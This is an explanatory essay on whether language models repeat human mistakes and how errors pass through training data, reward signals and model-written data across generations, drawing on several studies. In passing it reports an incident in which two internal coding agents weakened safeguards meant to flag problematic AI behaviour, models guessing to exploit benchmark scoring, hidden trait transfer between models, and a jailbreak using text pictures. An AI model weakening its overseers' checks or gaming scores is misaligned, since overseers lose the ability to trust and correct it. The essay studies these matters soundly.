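# Whether AI systems repeat human mistakes, and whether they can find and fix their own

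## What counts as a mistake, and what it means for an AI system to have designers

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Most of what it does comes from training on examples, not from instructions a programmer wrote. People supplied most of what goes into that training: the books, web pages and program code that the model learns to imitate, the ratings that mark some answers as better than others, and the software that runs the training. People make mistakes in all of these, which raises the questions of whether AI systems repeat human mistakes and whether they can find and fix their own.

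The question has become more practical now that the "designers" of a new model are a mix of people and earlier models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a system card (the report that accompanies a model's release) of September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI, and that its model was not close to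 replacing its researchers. These statements are just about compatible with METR's estimate, since 80% of a doubling is less than a doubling, and a tool can speed up a team without replacing anyone in it.

### One small program

Suppose a customer asks for a program that takes a whole number and returns its square. That request is the *specification*, the statement of what the program should do, and people judge the program's results against it. The programmer means to write n × n but types n + n. The plus sign is a *fault*, a defect in the program that exists whether or not anyone runs it. When someone enters 5 and gets 10, that is a *failure*, an occasion when the program gives a wrong result.

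The program correctly returns 4 for an input of 2, though, and 0 for an input of 0. It fails on every other whole number, but a tester who tried only those two would find nothing wrong.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault dormant until it has an effect and active once it does. It reserves "error" for an intermediate stage, in which part of the system's internal state is wrong but the user may never see the consequences. Writers on AI mostly call any wrong answer an error.

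Avižienis and colleagues also allow for a less obvious way to fail. A system can depart from its specification, or the specification can itself be a poor description of what the system was for. Say the customer is a landscaping firm that wants the areas of its plots, and someone has by now corrected the plus sign. The program meets its specification on every input. But some of the plots are oblong, and for those the firm gets the wrong area. Comparing the program with the specification will never turn this up, because the fault is in the specification. (The goal that an AI system pursues can be wrong in the same way.)

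To notice any of these failures, someone has to know the right answer. Testers call the source of that answer an *oracle*, a term that *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces to William Howden in 1978. In a later passage quoted on the software-testing site DevelopSense, Howden counted tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and even informal design descriptions as oracles. For squares, a printed table or another trusted program will do.

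Oracles can be wrong too. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes a miss, where a wrong result passes, from a false alarm, where a right result fails. An oracle that is a table misprinting the square of 5 as 10 would produce both, since it would pass the faulty program that returns 10 and fail the repaired one that returns 25. Barr and colleagues put this formally. Let G(a) mean that behaviour a is correct, and D(a) that the oracle accepts a. An oracle is sound if D(a) implies G(a), which rules out misses, and complete if G(a) implies D(a), which rules out false alarms. They write that test oracles cannot, in general, be both.

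A partial oracle can still be useful. No square is negative, so a tester who enters −3 into a squaring program and gets −6 knows the program is wrong without looking up any squares. Without a table of correct answers or a rule like this one, a person has to judge the output. This is usually the case for much of what people ask of a language model, such as a summary of a long contract.

### Turing's two kinds of error

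Some people once held that machines could not make mistakes. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) discussed a list of things that a machine supposedly could never do, including falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and making mistakes. He thought the claim about mistakes confused two kinds of mistake.

*Errors of functioning* come from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Philosophers like to ignore these errors and discuss abstract machines, which by definition cannot have them. In that sense, Turing said, machines never make mistakes. *Errors of conclusion* arise only when somebody attaches a meaning to the output. Once the typed symbols count as equations or English sentences, a machine in perfect working order can type a false one, such as "0 = 1". Turing also gave the example of a machine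 that draws general conclusions from the cases it has met, a method that is bound to produce some false conclusions. People make the same kind of mistake. Most English children, he remarked, decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

The stray plus sign could be classed as either kind of error. On Turing's wording it leads to an error of conclusion, since the hardware executed the program correctly. If the program counts as part of the machine, and the programmer's intention as the design, it is an error of functioning. The distinction hardly matters for hand-written code, because someone can find the plus sign and change it, but it matters more for a language model. When a model gives a false date, usually the computer has done its arithmetic correctly and there is no single line that a programmer got wrong. The model is much closer to Turing's machine that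 generalises from cases, and one of its generalisations has produced a false sentence.

Turing's paper also shows that a false answer need not be a failure. In his imitation game, an interrogator questions a machine and a person in writing and tries to tell which is which. Turing wrote that a machine programmed for the game would give some wrong answers on purpose, so that perfect arithmetic wouldn't give it away. "5 × 5 = 10" is false whatever the machine is designed to do, but it is a failure only if the specification requires true answers.

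### How a language model gets its behaviour

Turing doubted that anyone would want to write out the program of an adult mind by hand. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly by rewards and punishments. He expected that the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine, and that nothing it learnt this way would be completely certain to give the right result. Both points apply to language models, though they are trained differently.

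A language model consists of a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict how a text continues. In the first stage of training, software has the model predict the next word (or piece of a word) in a text and compares the prediction with the actual word. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual word more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Anthropic says the training data for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single 2026 model, includes information from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, so humans did not write all of it.

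After this stage the model can only continue text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that such a model treats an instruction as one more passage to complete, not as a command. Developers therefore train it further, and Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training runs that went wrong, distinguishes three ways of doing so:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations of good answers.
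- In preference tuning, people compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the sort they prefer. Often a second model learns to predict those preferences and does the scoring.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program does the scoring. It may run a unit test (a small automatic check on a piece of code) or look for an exact match with a known answer.

A scoring program of this kind is an oracle, and training on its scores reinforces the mistakes it fails to detect. If the tests for a squaring program used only the inputs 0 and 2, n + n would get full marks, and training would make the model more likely to write n + n again.

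On its own, a language model only produces text. A *coding agent* is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, the surrounding software (the "harness") runs it and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. This lets the agent write a program, run it, see it crash and change it. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable* describes agents that work for days at a time, hand parts of the job to sub-agents and write their own tests. An agent that writes its own tests supplies its own oracle, so if it has misread the specification, the program and the tests may well share the misreading.

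Turing wrote that a machine could help write its own programs, and could change them after observing the results of its own behaviour. He called these "possibilities of the near future".

### Code, data and the standard of scoring

The people who make a model shape its answers through the code they write, the data they supply and the standard they use to score it, rather than writing the answers themselves. Each of these three can introduce a fault.

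Training code is ordinary software, and faults in it can stay dormant for a long time. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that went unnoticed through the training of three models. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.)

The mechanism is simpler with data. If many people write the same false statement, it is what usually comes next in the text, so a model does well at its first task by predicting it. The choice of people also matters. *Large Language Models* (2026) lists unrepresentative labellers and almost entirely English data among the limits of one well-known training method.

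Mistakes in the standard can be harder to see, because the score looks good. Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes another case. After the company launched GPT-5.1, the use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI had trained the model with a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, that reward unintentionally gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to answers to the same problem that didn't.

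The habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting, where the reward had produced it. Creature words also became more common in answers without that setting, by nearly the same proportion. The parallel rise only suggests a link, but OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the examples used to fine-tune a later model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's explanation is that answers written by a model went back into the training data, which carried the fault in the scoring standard into the data.

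The goblins don't fit either of Turing's categories well, because no part broke and a metaphor about a goblin is not a false statement. The model did what its training rewarded, and the result was a failure only by a standard that nobody had thought to write down. It was people who noticed the problem. Users complained, and a safety researcher asked for a check on the word. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then helped compare the outputs and find the reward responsible.

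### Three questions in one

People who ask whether AI makes mistakes "like us" may be asking whether the system makes the same mistakes as people, whether it finds and fixes its own, or whether any procedure can show that it is reliable.

Answering one of these questions tells us very little about the others. A model might pick up every popular misconception in its training text and still correct most of them when told to look again. Another might make mistakes that no person would make and be unable to spot any of them. A system could also be reliable without anyone being able to show it. Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted", and they stress the need for justification. The repaired squaring program is right on every whole number (assuming the computer has room for the result), but a tester who has seen it give right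 answers for ten numbers needs other evidence, such as from reading the code, to show that it is right on the rest.

A common way to look for that justification is to use a second system, but how much this helps depends on whether the two fail independently. Two systems fail independently if they fail together only as often as chance predicts from their separate failure rates. For example, two fair dice each show a one on a sixth of throws, and both show a one on a thirty-sixth. If the dice are glued together with matching faces up, each still shows a one on a sixth of throws, but both now show a one on a sixth of throws too.

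Checking one model's work with another relies on the two models' errors being roughly independent. N-version programming, in which several separately written programs vote on the result, relies on the same assumption. Models that have learnt from much the same text could share many of their errors, and one has to measure how many they share.

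## How mistakes pass from people to models, and from one model to the next

### Copying the data

Suppose a thousand programs all need n × n at the same point, and in 300 of them the programmer typed n + n. When a model trains on these programs, the software charges it a penalty for each example, equal to −log of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. If the model gives the faulty version probability q and the correct version 1 − q, its average penalty is

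L(q) = −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q)

The average penalty is smallest, at about 0.61 (using natural logarithms), when q, the probability the model gives the fault, is 0.3. A model that gave the fault a probability of 1% would do much worse, at 1.39, and one that ruled it out completely would get an infinite penalty. A model therefore predicts best by making the mistake as often as people do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) states more generally that the optimal base model, meaning the model after this first stage of training, has exactly the same probabilities as its training text.

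How often the user gets n + n depends on how the software chooses from those probabilities. If it picks at random in proportion to them, the line is wrong 30% of the time. If it always picks the most probable option, the line is always right, but it would always be wrong if 60% of the programmers had made the mistake. The probabilities also depend on the surrounding text, so a careless-looking file may well make the mistake more likely.

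Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested this on 546 faults from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in open-source Java programs and the fixes programmers later made. They gave each model the code up to the faulty line and compared the line it wrote next with both the faulty version and the fixed one. In one case, the programmer had typed p1 where the code needed to read from an object called p2, and GPT-3.5 also wrote p1.

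On average, each model wrote 151 correct lines, 149 buggy ones, and about 246 that resembled neither version. The paper reports that 44.44% of the buggy lines were identical to the historical fault, but the counts in its results table come to 415 out of 1,043, or about 40%. The seven models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the open models CodeLlama-13B, Gemma-7B, StarCoder2-15B and CodeGEN-350M. All are now old, and they had to complete a line without being able to run code.

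The even split between correct and buggy lines sounds worse than it is, because every line in the test is one that a programmer had already got wrong. On ordinary lines, GPT-4 matched the correct code exactly 30% of the time, compared with 12% on the bug-prone ones. "Buggy" also includes lines that only looked more like the faulty version than the fixed one, since the researchers compared text and did not run the programs. (Ten volunteers agreed with this classification for 84% of the samples they saw.)

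On the older faults, 83% of GPT-4o's buggy lines were identical to the original fault. That share fell to about 21% on a second collection, whose faults dated from October 2021 to September 2023 and were less likely to be in the training data. But GPT-4o still wrote about as many buggy lines as correct ones on that collection. Memorised faults therefore probably account for many of the copies, but not for the mistakes as a whole. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, wrote 178 buggy lines and 192 correct ones on the older faults, and 37% of its buggy lines were copies.

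To show that a model copied a mistake, researchers need to know what was in its training data, which few developers publish. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, checked the top 50 models on a coding leaderboard and found only two with open training data, both versions of StarCoder2. Their study is the closest newer one to Guo's, but it also uses small models (StarCoder2 in three sizes, Mellum-4B and SmolLM3). They took 16,899 one-line Java bugs with their fixes and searched for both the buggy and the fixed code in the main code collection used to train these models. They found neither for 67% of the pairs, only the fix for 14%, only the bug for 7% and both for 13%.

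In all four groups, the models wrote the faulty line far more often than the fix. They did so most when the data contained only the fault, as one would expect if they were copying. Having only the fix in the data helped very little. StarCoder2 did about as badly with 15 billion weights as with 3 billion.

Copying can't be the whole explanation, because models also favored the faulty version when neither version was in the collection. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that these faults look natural. A programmer wrote each one, and it got past testing and perhaps a review. The dataset leaves out every line that a programmer got right the first time, so it can't show that models write more bad code than good code in general.

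The models in the same study had apparently learnt something about correct code as well as the faulty versions, though it often did not show in what they wrote. When the researchers scored each version by its least probable piece, the fix scored higher than the fault in 77–79% of the pairs where only the fault was in the training data. Other measures, such as the average probability, favoured the fault in those pairs.

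Some faults stay in the data after people have fixed them elsewhere. Jahanshahi and Mockus, cited by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, found that about 17% of the files in this collection are outdated copies, and that about 17% of the newer versions are bug fixes. By that count, around 3% of the files contain a fault that someone has already fixed.

Applying these rates to the models of late 2026 would be a mistake. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that bugs in model-written code often overlap with common human ones, but that low-level bugs become rarer as models improve, leaving mistakes of logic and meaning more prominent.

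### Ratings and scores

A model trained to imitate people makes a mistake about as often as they do. Training a model to get a higher score can make the mistake more common. For example, if raters prefer the worse of two kinds of answer 55% of the time, a model that always gives the worse kind will get a higher average rating than one that always gives the better kind.

Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, according to work by Sharma and colleagues cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). They also often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hesitant one, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that a model trained to predict people's ratings inherits this preference. A fluent fabrication can then score higher than an admission of ignorance. This can happen even if the raters believe nothing false, because they may favor an answer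 for something other than its accuracy or have too little time to check it.

Automatic scoring doesn't depend on the raters' tastes, but people still choose the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual rule encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with no idea of someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so guessing has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

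Exams for people often use the same rule, and students bluff on them too. Kalai and colleagues think that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, while developers mostly judge models by exams. They compare two imaginary models with the same knowledge, one that indicates when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The model that guesses scores higher on most benchmarks, so a developer who chooses by score will pick the model that makes more false statements.

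If a wrong answer instead loses a point, a model that is right with probability c has an expected score of c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1 from answering, so answering raises its expected score only when c is above one half. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising models for expressing uncertainty. They doubt that adding a few tests for invented facts would help much while all the other tests still reward guessing.

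### Mistakes that nobody made

A model would make errors even if its training text contained none. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing the task of producing true statements with the task of recognising them.

Let V be the set of true statements a model might produce and E the set of false ones. Now imagine a quiz in which half of the statements come from the training text, which contains only true ones, and the other half are false statements picked at random. The model can serve as a judge by accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. The proof then shows that

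error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the quiz it misjudges) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after the first stage of training.

For example, each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, nothing in the text distinguishes the true date from the others, so the judge gets half the quiz wrong. The bound is then close to 1, and nearly every date the model produces for such people will be wrong. An earlier result by Kalai and Vempala covers facts that appear just once. If 20% of birthdays occur only once in the text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

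A model can avoid the bound by always replying "I don't know" or by only reciting its training text, but such a model isn't much use and no longer matches the text's probabilities. The bound also applies only to the base model. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, if the scoring doesn't penalize that reply.

Other errors come from the form in which the model receives text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, and the model gets a number for each token instead of its letters. Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. Kalai and colleagues do not attribute these errors to tokens in particular, but a token does not directly show the model its spelling. A model can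 avoid this problem by writing the word out letter by letter before counting.

A model can also go wrong because the right answer is unusual. If a program needs n + n where most programs have n × n, the model may write n × n because it is more common, even if every programmer in the training data was right. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found something similar with faults in operators that act on a single value, such as a missing "not". All the models favoured the faulty version, even when only the fix was in the training data. For Mellum-4B, the count was 18 to 5. The researchers suggest that the faulty pattern may be far more common in code generally, where it may often be correct. The sample is very small.

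### From one model to the next

When developers train a model on text that other models wrote, as happened with OpenAI's goblins, the model can learn a mistake that no person has made.

The best-known warning about this is a 2024 result by Shumailov and colleagues on what they called model collapse. They trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and the text got worse from one generation to the next. Rare content disappeared first, because a sample of the old model's output can miss it by chance. Suppose a fact appears on average in one of every thousand documents the old model writes, and a new model learns from a thousand of them. The chance that none contains the fact is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, and if that happens, later generations can't learn the fact either, since each learns only from the one before.

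The experiment discarded most of the human text after the first generation, which developers have no reason to do. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, the decline stopped. The human text reintroduces rare facts each time, but it also reintroduces human mistakes, so mixing in real data prevents collapse but doesn't fix the 30% of programs with n + n. Collapse itself is likely to leave common misconceptions in place and may remove corrections that few people have written down.

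Filtering the data may not stop a bad habit from spreading. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a habit can pass between models through data that appears unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the method in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct one model, the "teacher", to love cats and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything other than numbers and separators. Then they train a "student", which starts as the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these lists. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before training.

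Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It depended on LoRA, a training method that uses less compute because it leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The effect was weak or absent with too few or too many extra weights, and it vanished when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the model's opening instruction. One student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 97.9% of answers under the prompt used in its training, which began "You are ChatGPT", but in 0.9% under the prompt "You are Qwen".

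So number lists don't reliably pass on a preference, at least in small open models. Large models may differ. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's own service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models. The experiments also dealt with harmless preferences, such as favourite animals, trees and bands, so they don't show whether a tendency to make a certain programming mistake would spread in the same way. Still, the preference sometimes got through even after the filter removed every word about cats or wolves, so a model can pick up a trait from a dataset that shows no visible sign of it.

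Models also influence their successors by doing some of the work of building them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how well its coding agents do research tasks that staff give them. In October, the agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

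OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, so the rise does not measure ability alone. The figures also leave out work that people kept for themselves, so they do not show how much of all AI research is done by AI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the use of agents grew across the stages of research between January and August 2026, but that agents rarely did high-level planning. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) converts the 25% into a 75% failure rate, though some tasks in that 75% may have needed only a little human help.

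Mistakes may spread more through the tasks an agent completes than through those it fails, because somebody usually notices when an agent gets stuck. A fault left behind in a completed task can go into the code or data for the next model. Monitoring is a sensitive job because a problem that the monitor misses in a training run can end up in the finished model.

### Counting faults over several generations

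A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how faults might build up. Let F be the number of faults in the present generation, counting those in its data, code and scoring. Before the next generation, people and agents find and repair a share r of them, and the new work adds n more:

next F = (1 − r) × F + n

The number of faults settles at F = n/r, where repairs (r × F) equal new faults (n). With r = 0.3 and n = 10, that is about 33. Starting from 100 faults, the next generations have 80, 66 and 56. Starting from none, they have 10, 17 and 22. The distance from 33 shrinks by 30% each generation, so the starting number soon has little effect. Either halving the number of new faults or doubling the repair rate lowers the final level to about 17.

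If no check can detect a certain kind of fault, then r = 0 for that kind, the formula becomes F + n, and the number of faults never falls. Suppose that nine of the ten new faults in each generation are detectable and one is not. The detectable faults level off at 9/0.3 = 30. The undetectable ones start at zero, reach 30 after thirty generations, and outnumber the detectable ones from then on. Throughout, a team that measured its repair rate on the faults it knew about would get a steady 30%.

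In practice r can change. The error in Anthropic's training code that Redwood Research described lasted through three models before somebody found it. The formula also treats all faults as equally serious and equally easy to find, but faults differ in both respects.

A more worrying assumption is that n stays the same regardless of how many faults already exist. If the present generation helps to build the next, its faults can cause new ones or weaken the checks. EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI incident report from October 2026 in which two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Suppose each existing fault causes b new ones on average, on top of the n that arise anyway. The number of faults then settles at n/(r − b) if b is smaller than r. With r = 0.3 and b = 0.1, that is 50 instead of 33. With b = 0.3, the faults caused by existing ones cancel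 out the repairs, so the count rises by ten every generation and never settles.

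## Whether people and AI systems make the same mistakes

The repair rate in that model depends on the checks, and people designed most of today's checks to catch human mistakes. Hospital staff write on a patient's limb so that the surgeon operates on the right one. Casinos rotate their dealers because people who do one task for too long start making mistakes. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives these examples and argues that such safeguards suit AI systems poorly because their mistakes are different.

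Whether people and AI systems make the same mistakes depends partly on what counts as the same mistake. Two pupils who forget to carry a digit in different sums make the same kind of mistake, and a teacher who knows about carrying can spot both errors. But if the pupils mark each other's work, how many errors they catch depends on whether they slip on the same sums.

### Scattered and confident

Schneier and Sanders say people make mistakes at the edges of what they know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, will do worse when tired, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. They think a language model's mistakes are spread more evenly, so it might be as likely to make a calculus error as to produce the claim that cabbages eat goats. Its answers also sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong.

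Their January 2025 essay offers examples, not measurements. Its claim that AI mistakes are spread evenly across tasks has held up least well. OpenAI's agents do far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to serve models, so anyone who has seen their success rates knows where to expect more mistakes. A narrower claim still holds, which is that an AI system's success at a hard task is a poor guide to its success at an easy one. Nearly anyone who can write a working program can count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but DeepSeek-V3, which can write programs, repeatedly got the count wrong.

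The models' confidence may not be permanent. If Kalai and colleagues are right, it comes largely from scoring rules that developers could change.

It is still true that models don't get tired, so rotating them the way casinos rotate dealers would achieve nothing. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question many times in different words and combining the answers. Few people would put up with being questioned that way.

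They also concede that people show some of the same strange behavior. A small change in wording can change a model's answer, and pollsters see the same effect in people. Some tricks for getting a model to break its rules, such as saying that the request is only a joke, are tricks that people use on each other. Other tricks would not fool a person. For example, one group of researchers got a model to answer dangerous questions by spelling out words as pictures made of typed symbols.

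### Wrong answers to grid puzzles

Two solvers with the same score may have made completely different mistakes, so comparing their mistakes means examining the wrong answers themselves. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to work out which rule produced each wrong answer to a set of abstract puzzles. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid.

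The human answers came from an existing collection with more than 1,700 participants. The machine answers came from two open models that reason before answering, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, and the researchers ran the second at low, medium and high effort. They first threw out answers that looked like slips of the mouse, such as large grids with only one or two wrong cells. For each remaining wrong answer they then searched for a program that would produce it:

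1. They took a correct program for the puzzle, written in a small programming language made for these grids.
2. They showed a language model the puzzle, the program and the wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would give that answer. It had 15 attempts, with a limit of two, four or eight changed lines.
3. They ran each altered program and kept it only if it did reproduce the wrong answer (give or take two cells on larger grids).

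For the squaring program, the method would explain the answer 10 for an input of 5 by changing n × n to n + n. The last step matters because a language model can easily suggest a change that sounds plausible but doesn't work.

The search found a program for 49.1% of the human wrong attempts, and for the models the share ranged from 51.5% for Qwen to 62.8% for GPT-OSS at low effort. The remaining errors may need more changes than the search allowed, or may follow no rule. LeGris and colleagues' conclusions about similarity therefore apply to the errors that are close to a correct solution, where one would expect to find some pattern.

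Among those errors, people and models shared two patterns. One was using a rule that fits only some of the examples. Doubling, for instance, fits 0 → 0 and 2 → 4 but not 5 → 25. In one of the real puzzles, the rule was to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matched a program that picked the rightmost shape instead, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Such partial rules accounted for about 21% of the human errors that the search could explain, and 20% to 40% of the models'.

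The other habit was to simplify. On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, the programs found for human errors were 19.1% shorter than the correct ones. The search method favours short programs because it can replace or drop lines but never add any. When the researchers ran the same search on correct answers, the programs came out 5.2% shorter, so the errors account for about 14 percentage points. The equivalent figure was 11.9% for Qwen and 29.3% for GPT-OSS at low effort, and GPT-OSS simplified less as its effort went up. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people and models both stop searching once they have a rule that seems good enough.

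People and AI systems also differed in which examples their partly correct rules fitted. When a person's rule fitted only some of the examples, it was more likely to fit the first ones on the screen (41%) than the last ones (17%), as if people formed a rule early and stopped checking. Among the AI systems, only GPT-OSS at high effort showed a similar pattern (36% against 22%). Puzzle designers may put the simpler examples first, which could also explain the pattern in people.

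The researchers also trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by counting the operations in each program. A classifier's score is roughly the chance that, given one human error and one machine error from the same puzzle, it correctly identifies which is which, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.65–0.69 overall. They scored 0.68–0.77 on GPT-OSS at low and medium effort, where it was less accurate than people. On the two settings that were more accurate than people, they scored 0.57–0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing. Operation counts describe a program crudely, so a more detailed description might separate human and machine errors better.

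People and the models were much less alike in which puzzles they got wrong than in the kinds of mistakes they made. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between people's success rates and each model's was only 0.30–0.34 (1 would mean that the two rank the puzzles identically by difficulty, and 0 that there is no relation). The correlation among the models was 0.49–0.82, but three of the four are GPT-OSS at different settings, which would be expected to agree.

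So if checking a model's answer meant solving the puzzle again, a person would share fewer of the model's failures than another model would. But the person would also be wrong more often, and would therefore raise many false alarms. People got 59.9% of the puzzles right on a single attempt, compared with 80.6% for Qwen.

### Everyday reasoning

The grid puzzles are deliberately unlike anything in ordinary life. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) instead gave 142 people and 46 models short stories about familiar things. In one, soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to choose whether the soup gets "warmer" or "colder". The official answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. People chose the official answer 71% of the time on average.

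The researchers sorted the 433 questions into 11 categories and split each category into questions about an outcome and questions about its cause, which made 22 groups. Across these groups, human accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with the answers of gemma-4-12b, a small open model from Google. For instance, both people and the model did worse when asked where a painting north of Ali is after Ali turns around than when asked the same question about a city, though turning around moves neither the painting nor the city.

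The correlation of 0.89 shows only that the same groups of questions were hard for both people and the model. Averaging over a group hides disagreement about single questions. The model was also less accurate than people, with 61% of its answers correct. Studdiford and Lupyan chose to feature this model because it fitted the human data best. In a further set of stories that differed only in one object, the correlation between people and the same model was 0.40.

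Inattention alone does not explain the human errors. When participants in a second group saw a question again, a wrong first answer made a wrong second answer about 3.8 times as likely, and some participants wrote justifications for their wrong choices. This counts against half of the contrast that Schneier and Sanders draw, because people, too, go wrong repeatedly and without any sign of ignorance on questions that feel easy.

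Some of the shared errors may not be errors. When the story had coffee on the table, 79% of people said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same when the story had stew instead. A reader could reasonably assume that the story mentions a stove because somebody is about to heat the stew. The researchers accept that the stories are somewhat ambiguous and say that they asked only for the likelier of two answers. But an answer key is questionable when nearly everybody disagrees with it, and people and models may just be reading the stories in the same way.

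Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the source of the resemblance in the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They ran a model on one story, replaced a single head's output with that head's output on a slightly different story, and measured how much the model's answer changed. They classed a head as sensitive to content if swapping "painting" for "mountain" changed the answer more than swapping "north" for "south", and as sensitive to the abstract relation if the reverse held.

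Next they switched off the content-sensitive heads, and the model's answers quickly stopped resembling people's. Switching off the abstract heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. The result held across the 15 models they analysed this way. It supports their view that these models answer like people because they match familiar patterns, and that people probably do much the same. The claim about people is an inference, because the same experiment can't be done on human participants.

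In the everyday study, the most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, partly by avoiding mistakes that people often make. On the grid puzzles, the better models' errors were the hardest to tell from human ones. These results are compatible because the everyday study compared which questions people and models got wrong, while the grid-puzzle classifiers compared the kinds of error made on puzzles that both had failed. A model can correctly answer questions that people often get wrong and still make a humanlike error when it does fail, such as applying too simple a rule.

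### Six decision biases

Psychologists have found many ways that irrelevant details sway human judgement, and several research groups have tested language models for the same biases. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen for six of these biases. Each of 30 workplace scenarios came in two versions that differed only in a detail that should not affect the answer. To test anchoring, for example, one version contained a number that people's estimates tend to drift towards.

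The models answered by choosing an option on a numbered scale, ten times for each version and setting. If C is the average option chosen without the irrelevant detail, T the average with it, and n the number of options, the score is

s = k × (T − C) / (n − 1)

where k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction expected of people. With eleven options, a shift from 4.0 to 5.6 in the human direction gives 1.6/10 = 0.16. That is about the average for anchoring, and all seven models shifted that way.

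| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | drift towards a number they have just seen | +0.163 |
| Framing | change their appetite for risk when gains become losses in the wording | −0.336 |
| Loss aversion | weigh losses more heavily than equal gains | −0.586 |
| Confirmation | favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 |
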